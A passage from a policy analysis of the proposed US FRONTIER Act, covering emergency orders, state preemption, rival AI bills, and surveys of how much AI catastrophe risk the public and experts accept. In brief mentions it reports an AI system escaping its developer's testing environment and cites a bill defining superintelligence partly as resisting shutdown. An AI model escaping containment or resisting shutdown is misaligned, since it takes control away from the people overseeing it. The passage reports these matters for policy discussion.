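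Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but they couldn't review its merits until a final order followed. A Secretary could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on weak evidence, then let the order lapse without ever defending its merits in court. The Secretary couldn't issue another without materially different facts, but 45 days off the market could itself punish a company that earns most of its revenue from its newest model.

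The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, a present risk is enough even if the disaster isn't close. The Secretary also doesn't have to weigh benefits. The invented model with a 10% yearly chance of killing 10,000 people would pass the IVO's test but could still be subject to an emergency order the next day. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the sponsors could easily resolve the conflict by writing one standard for both the IVO and the Secretary.

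### Whether section 8 would have stopped the June order

The bill includes a clause meant to stop officials from avoiding these safeguards. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 8 would be the only means by which any federal actor, explicitly including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any such action taken under another law.

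Whether the clause would have blocked an export-control order like Lutnick's depends on why the order was issued. Anthropic would have had a decent argument that the clause applied, because the order followed a report of bypassed cyberattack safeguards and the department told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. The clause also covers actions taken "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk, so Lutnick could not have avoided it just by adding a second reason.

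But his letter gave no reason, and its probable legal basis concerned emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. A department familiar with the FRONTIER Act would write its next letter only about foreign access, without mentioning mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the department's real reason was different, and judges often defer to the executive on this subject. The clause would probably have made the June order riskier for the department without reliably preventing it.

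It would also give officials an incentive to claim a lesser danger. An official who believed a model could help kill thousands of people would have to make findings and meet deadlines, while one who claimed a lesser danger, such as $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, could keep using export controls with none of those duties. Congress could avoid this by applying the clause to every restriction based on a model's capabilities or safeguards, whatever danger the official claims.

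Customers would gain less than developers from the FRONTIER Act's right to sue over an improper restriction. Legion LegalTech sued over the June order (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the Act expressly gives this right only to the developer, which may prefer to stay on good terms with the department. For the same reason, the clause would do little about informal requests like the one that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

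If Lutnick had used section 8, he could still have kept both models switched off for all eighteen days, because a provisional order can last 45 days. But he would have had to state what Anthropic must do before it could switch them back on. The committees that oversee the department would have had those criteria by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to ask him for them.

### State laws and rival bills

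The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, though a court might have to decide whether existing duties count as "new". The clause has no start date, so it would apparently take effect immediately, while federal duties such as publishing a framework would begin a year later. During that year, developers might not have to follow either set of rules.

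In return, the federal rules on incident reports would be stronger. Developers would have 72 hours to report any loss of control over a frontier model or any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The state laws do not cover many of these near misses. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, cited an AI system that had just escaped its developer's testing environment and said in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, developers would report to the Under Secretary in confidence, and Congress would receive only an anonymised yearly summary.

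The June draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. At a debate in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act as introduced covers a narrower set of state laws, but its ban never expires. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued at the same debate that companies need one set of rules nationwide and that inconsistent rules are hardest on small firms. His argument is stronger for privacy or age checks than for this bill, because the bill puts its main duties on companies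 that have spent at least $1 billion.

Other members of Congress would divide the work differently. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several of their proposals, including two that would give more of the technical work to a public agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for the secure use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

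Mandatory review by a government agency would end assessors' dependence on their clients, and voters would know whom to blame for a bad test. But developers could outbid the agency for the staff it needs, and a President who could dismiss the agency's head could still influence its verdicts. Someone would also still have to make the value judgement about how much risk to allow, because NIST's testers would need that answer just as an IVO would.

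The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one of these bills in which legislators would decide for themselves how much risk is tolerable. It would forbid the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had created a federal safety agency. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Models already on sale speed up AI research, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on how many of the criteria a system had to meet. Like the Delaney clause, the ban would make responsibility very clear but would be hard to adjust if the definition proved wrong.

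Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals only with emergencies. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before the harm occurs, but on evidence that is easier to dispute. Congress could write the two powers to work together. Otherwise, section 8's exclusivity clause might prevent the Homeland Security Secretary from acting on a danger that was still unfolding.

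### Prospects in the new Congress

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Obernolte hoped it would get a hearing in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger bill. By mid-November, the Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

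The next version of the bill will probably be different. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

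She has also changed the clause on state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a summary she released on 19 November adopts "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. This answers Haworth's complaint, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. A state law that capped the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 would clearly be stricter than the benefit test in the earlier example. It is harder to compare a state law that required more frequent audits with a federal law that gave auditors better access.

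A larger Democratic majority does not make the bill likely to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republican senators would have to support this one. President Trump could then veto it, and his administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, which is hard to reconcile with letting stricter state laws stand. To override a veto, Democrats would need votes from about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan may therefore have to choose between a bill that her party prefers and one that Obernolte could help get past the President.

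## Measuring how much AI risk the public and experts accept

The FRONTIER Act would have assessors weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give a disaster. To set that weight themselves, legislators would need some idea of how much risk their voters are willing to accept. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to measure this for other technologies by studying the risks people already live with or by asking them.

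### What people live with and what they say they want

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, who later suggested a limit for American reactors, used behaviour to study how much risk people accept. He assumed that society had found an acceptable balance of risk and benefit for familiar technologies by trial and error, so he could infer people's preferences from accident statistics. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, measured in money. People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those that others imposed on them. The risk they accepted also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous.

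Starr judged nuclear power in the same way. He estimated that four deaths a year were connected with each million-kilowatt conventional power station, and used that figure as a standard for nuclear plants. But the NRC advisory committee's 1980 figures for coal were between 8 and 160 deaths for about the same output. People had put up with the same power stations all along, but hardly any of them had seen either figure, so it is hard to say whether they had accepted four deaths or 160.

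For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. Participants also judged how much safer each would have to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable. They thought most current risks were too high. Their ratings of current risk bore little relation to their ratings of benefit, but they accepted more risk from activities they considered more beneficial. They tolerated less risk from hazards that they dreaded or could not control.

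The two studies' results differ partly because Starr counted whatever risks people put up with as acceptable. A family may live next to a polluting factory because it can't afford to move or doesn't know about the fumes. Survey respondents can ask for safer cars without paying for them. Judging by behaviour therefore probably overstates how much risk people accept, and relying on survey answers probably understates it.

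People's behaviour is almost useless as evidence of how much risk from frontier AI they accept. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, which suggests that they accept the risks of using one. But people who never use a chatbot are just as exposed to an attack that a model made possible, so the choice to use one doesn't show what anyone thinks of that danger.

Survey answers are more informative but still limited. The 1978 results suggest that people would tolerate little risk of an AI catastrophe, because it would be involuntary, unfamiliar and hard to control. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about AI in ten years' time on scales where zero was neutral. They gave an average risk score of 57% to AI that humans can no longer control and 68% to misuse by criminals, which they also thought much more likely. Researchers can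 use such scores to rank dangers, but can't convert them into a yearly probability. Cole and Withey reviewed the early research in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (1981) and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

### What experts said about thresholds

The most detailed evidence on expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part between mid-September and mid-October 2024, and 116 finished the questionnaire. Among those who gave their sector, between a fifth and a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society.

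The survey had 98 statements grouped under 13 questions, on subjects such as what thresholds should measure, who should verify them and what should happen when a system exceeds one. Participants rated the statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings on who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
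| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies, for example with governments setting the outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts clearly rejected the arrangement in the American state laws, where each developer chooses its own limit. They also showed little enthusiasm for governments acting alone, whereas Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit. The result doesn't settle who would appoint a panel or who would decide if its members disagreed. The statements also grouped legislatures, ministers and regulators as "governments", so the answers can't show whether the experts would prefer an elected or an appointed body.

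Participants wanted academics to contribute most (1.43) and the general public least (0.66), with AI companies in between (1.12). Some warned that the public lacks the technical knowledge to contribute usefully. That is a fair reason not to ask the public how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from deciding how much help is acceptable.

Participants gave lukewarm support to justifying a risk threshold by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). Starr's method of inferring preferences from everyday behaviour scored −0.02. Participants were keener on something like the British nuclear scheme, with one level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and another below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91). Between the two, they thought a developer should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly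 disproportionate (0.90). The average score was zero for automatically blocking a release that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because participants considered risk estimates unreliable.

The survey covered how to set a limit but not what the limit should be, so it can't supply a number. Its sample was also narrow. Nearly half of those who gave a country were in the United States or Britain, and the researchers call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. They report that people from business were less willing than others to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds (an average of −0.08 against 0.70). But the business averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, so that comparison may rest on as few as 12 people from business.

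A public consultation with six open-ended questions ran on the OECD's website alongside the survey, from 26 July to 1 October 2024. It drew 45 participants, at least three of whom had also taken the expert survey. This group was hardly more representative of the public than the 24 organisations and individuals who commented on Britain's nuclear limits in 1988. Twelve participants stressed using expert assessment to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. Participants most often recommended *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which Schuett co-wrote.

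*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that acceptable levels of harm to human life need democratic deliberation, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have meanwhile promoted their own risk tolerances. This criticism applies partly to the survey, because its organisers invited researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, among many others. But it doesn't discredit the answers, since people from the industry might have been expected to favour company control, and the group as a whole rejected it.

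### Polls that ask what people would give up

Opinion polls have more representative samples but usually ask vaguer questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed by the AP-NORC polling centre between 24 and 28 September 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Since respondents could call every goal important, their answers don't show which goals they would sacrifice.

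A CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults a week earlier found similarly mixed views (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most respondents worried that people would use AI to harm others, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop AI completely.

Other polls make people choose between safety and speed or staying in the lead. According to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on a Quinnipiac University poll, 81% of Americans put safety ahead of staying in the lead. On the pace of development, 30% wanted a pause to assess the systems' safety, 47% wanted a slowdown for the same purpose, 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one. The report gives neither the exact wording nor the sample size. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says four in five Americans, including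 almost 80% of Republicans, support keeping safety rules even if development slows, but he doesn't name the poll.

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, polled 1,228 Americans about specific AI rules in January 2025. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% supported mandatory safety measures together with approval by a government board before release, while 7% preferred no regulation. When the only options were a ban on more powerful AI or no regulation, 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation.

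The share of Americans who would halt development is 30% in one poll and 48% in the other. The answer options probably explain much of the difference, because someone who wants moderate regulation has to pick an extreme when a poll has no moderate option. It may also matter that a pause is milder than a ban, and opinion may have changed between January 2025 and September 2026.

The polls agree enough for a legislator to reasonably infer that most voters would accept slower development in return for more safety. But she can't tell from them whether voters would accept a delay of three months or ten years, or how much safer the models would have to become to justify it.

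She learns even less from elections. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the voter backlash of November 2026, and a vote for a candidate who worries about AI doesn't show whether the voter would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 risk. Voters also may not want politicians to express their risk tolerance for them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either party.

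### Asking for a number

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey that came closer to measuring acceptable risk as a number. Of the 933 Australians surveyed, 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and lengthening lives by 20 years.

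Answers like these imply how much risk a year's delay must remove for people to accept it. If a majority would wait ten years to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk, and each year of waiting counts equally, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes 0.45 points. The fifty-year answer implies that 0.09 points would be enough. The fivefold difference comes only from the length of delay the pollsters offered, so neither figure reliably estimates the smallest reduction people would accept for a year's delay. Many respondents may have been endorsing caution in general without thinking much about how long they would wait.

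The question about climate change and longer lives is the closest to the benefit test in the FRONTIER Act, and respondents split evenly on it. That result gives legislators no mandate for a limit above or below 1%.

In the same survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, which Noetel says causes about 150 deaths a year. How much AI risk this standard allows depends on how people count. If they count expected deaths, it allows a 1.5% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10,000 people, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 53 million of one that kills all 8 billion people alive. Few of these respondents can have meant to allow a disaster that kills 10,000 people every 67 years or so.

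Even specialists can give inconsistent estimates of small probabilities. In one survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from losing control of AI was 10%, but the median for extinction from AI in general was 5%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be the higher of the two. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain some of the discrepancy. These researchers were estimating a risk rather than saying how much they would accept, but stating a tolerance also requires reasoning about small probabilities.

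Some critics think such questions create the worry they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to join a later survey in the same series for this reason. A question about a 1% risk of catastrophe may similarly lead respondents to assume that someone competent has calculated that figure.

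### What deliberation can add

Another objection is that a majority may choose policies that harm other people, which better wording would not prevent. A healthy thirty-year-old who supports a ten-year delay may lose little, while someone with a disease that AI might help to cure could die waiting. A majority could also accept a risk that falls largely on foreigners, whom national pollsters don't survey.

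Deliberative methods are meant to address these problems. Organisers randomly select a group that resembles the population, brief them on the arguments, and let them question experts who disagree. Participants talk in small groups before they answer, and in a citizens' assembly they also write joint recommendations. They could see the same danger described as 1% a century and as roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and reconsider if they had accepted one and refused the other. They would also hear from patients who need new treatments and from people worried about attacks, though foreigners and future generations would still need others to speak for them.

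Random selection matters because people who volunteer to discuss AI can be unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% range. The median was 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Self-selection is one likely reason for the gap, but the Harvard question was also worded differently, had respondents choose a range instead of writing in a number, and was asked more than two years later.

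Britain has tried deliberation on narrower questions about AI. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, and health researchers in Manchester convened two citizens' juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions if it could not be both. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but put more weight on explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator drew on their conclusions in guidance it published the next year.

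The People's Panel on AI had less influence. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought together 11 randomly chosen members of the public around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. They called for a global body to govern AI and for citizens to have a central role in British policy, but no official body had agreed to act on their advice.

Neither group had to say how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, but their experience suggests that an assembly needs a sponsor with a decision to make. Ireland's parliament went further on abortion. It established an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair in 2016, examined the assembly's recommendations in committee, and put a constitutional change to a referendum in 2018.

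Deliberation has its own weaknesses. Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result, a group of 11 or 36 people may differ from the country by chance, and voters who did not attend may not recognise the group's conclusions as theirs. A legislature could run several assemblies with different briefing teams. If the assemblies set very different limits, the legislature would know not to treat any one of them as the will of the public.

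### Which decisions this evidence can inform

Opinion research is most useful for deciding whether to regulate and who should bear the burden of proof, because people can answer those questions without judging small probabilities. The 73% who favoured approval before release in effect wanted developers to bear that burden, as drug companies do. That figure comes from one poll whose sponsor favours regulation, but the other polls also suggest support for stricter rules.

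An assembly could probably give legislators a range for the tolerable level of risk and some of the weights they need. Participants could say whether one disaster that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths, and by roughly how much. Counting the disaster as ten times worse would make the highest probability permitted under the FRONTIER Act's test ten times lower. Legislators would still have to choose the final figure and protect people whom the majority had overlooked.

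The public can contribute less to how risk is estimated, beyond saying which harms to count. A poll on whether to release a particular model would be worthless, because respondents would not have seen the test results and could not safely be shown all of them. In an emergency, there would be no time to consult the public. But an assembly could consider in advance how strong the evidence should be before an official halts a model, and whose consent the official should need to keep it switched off.
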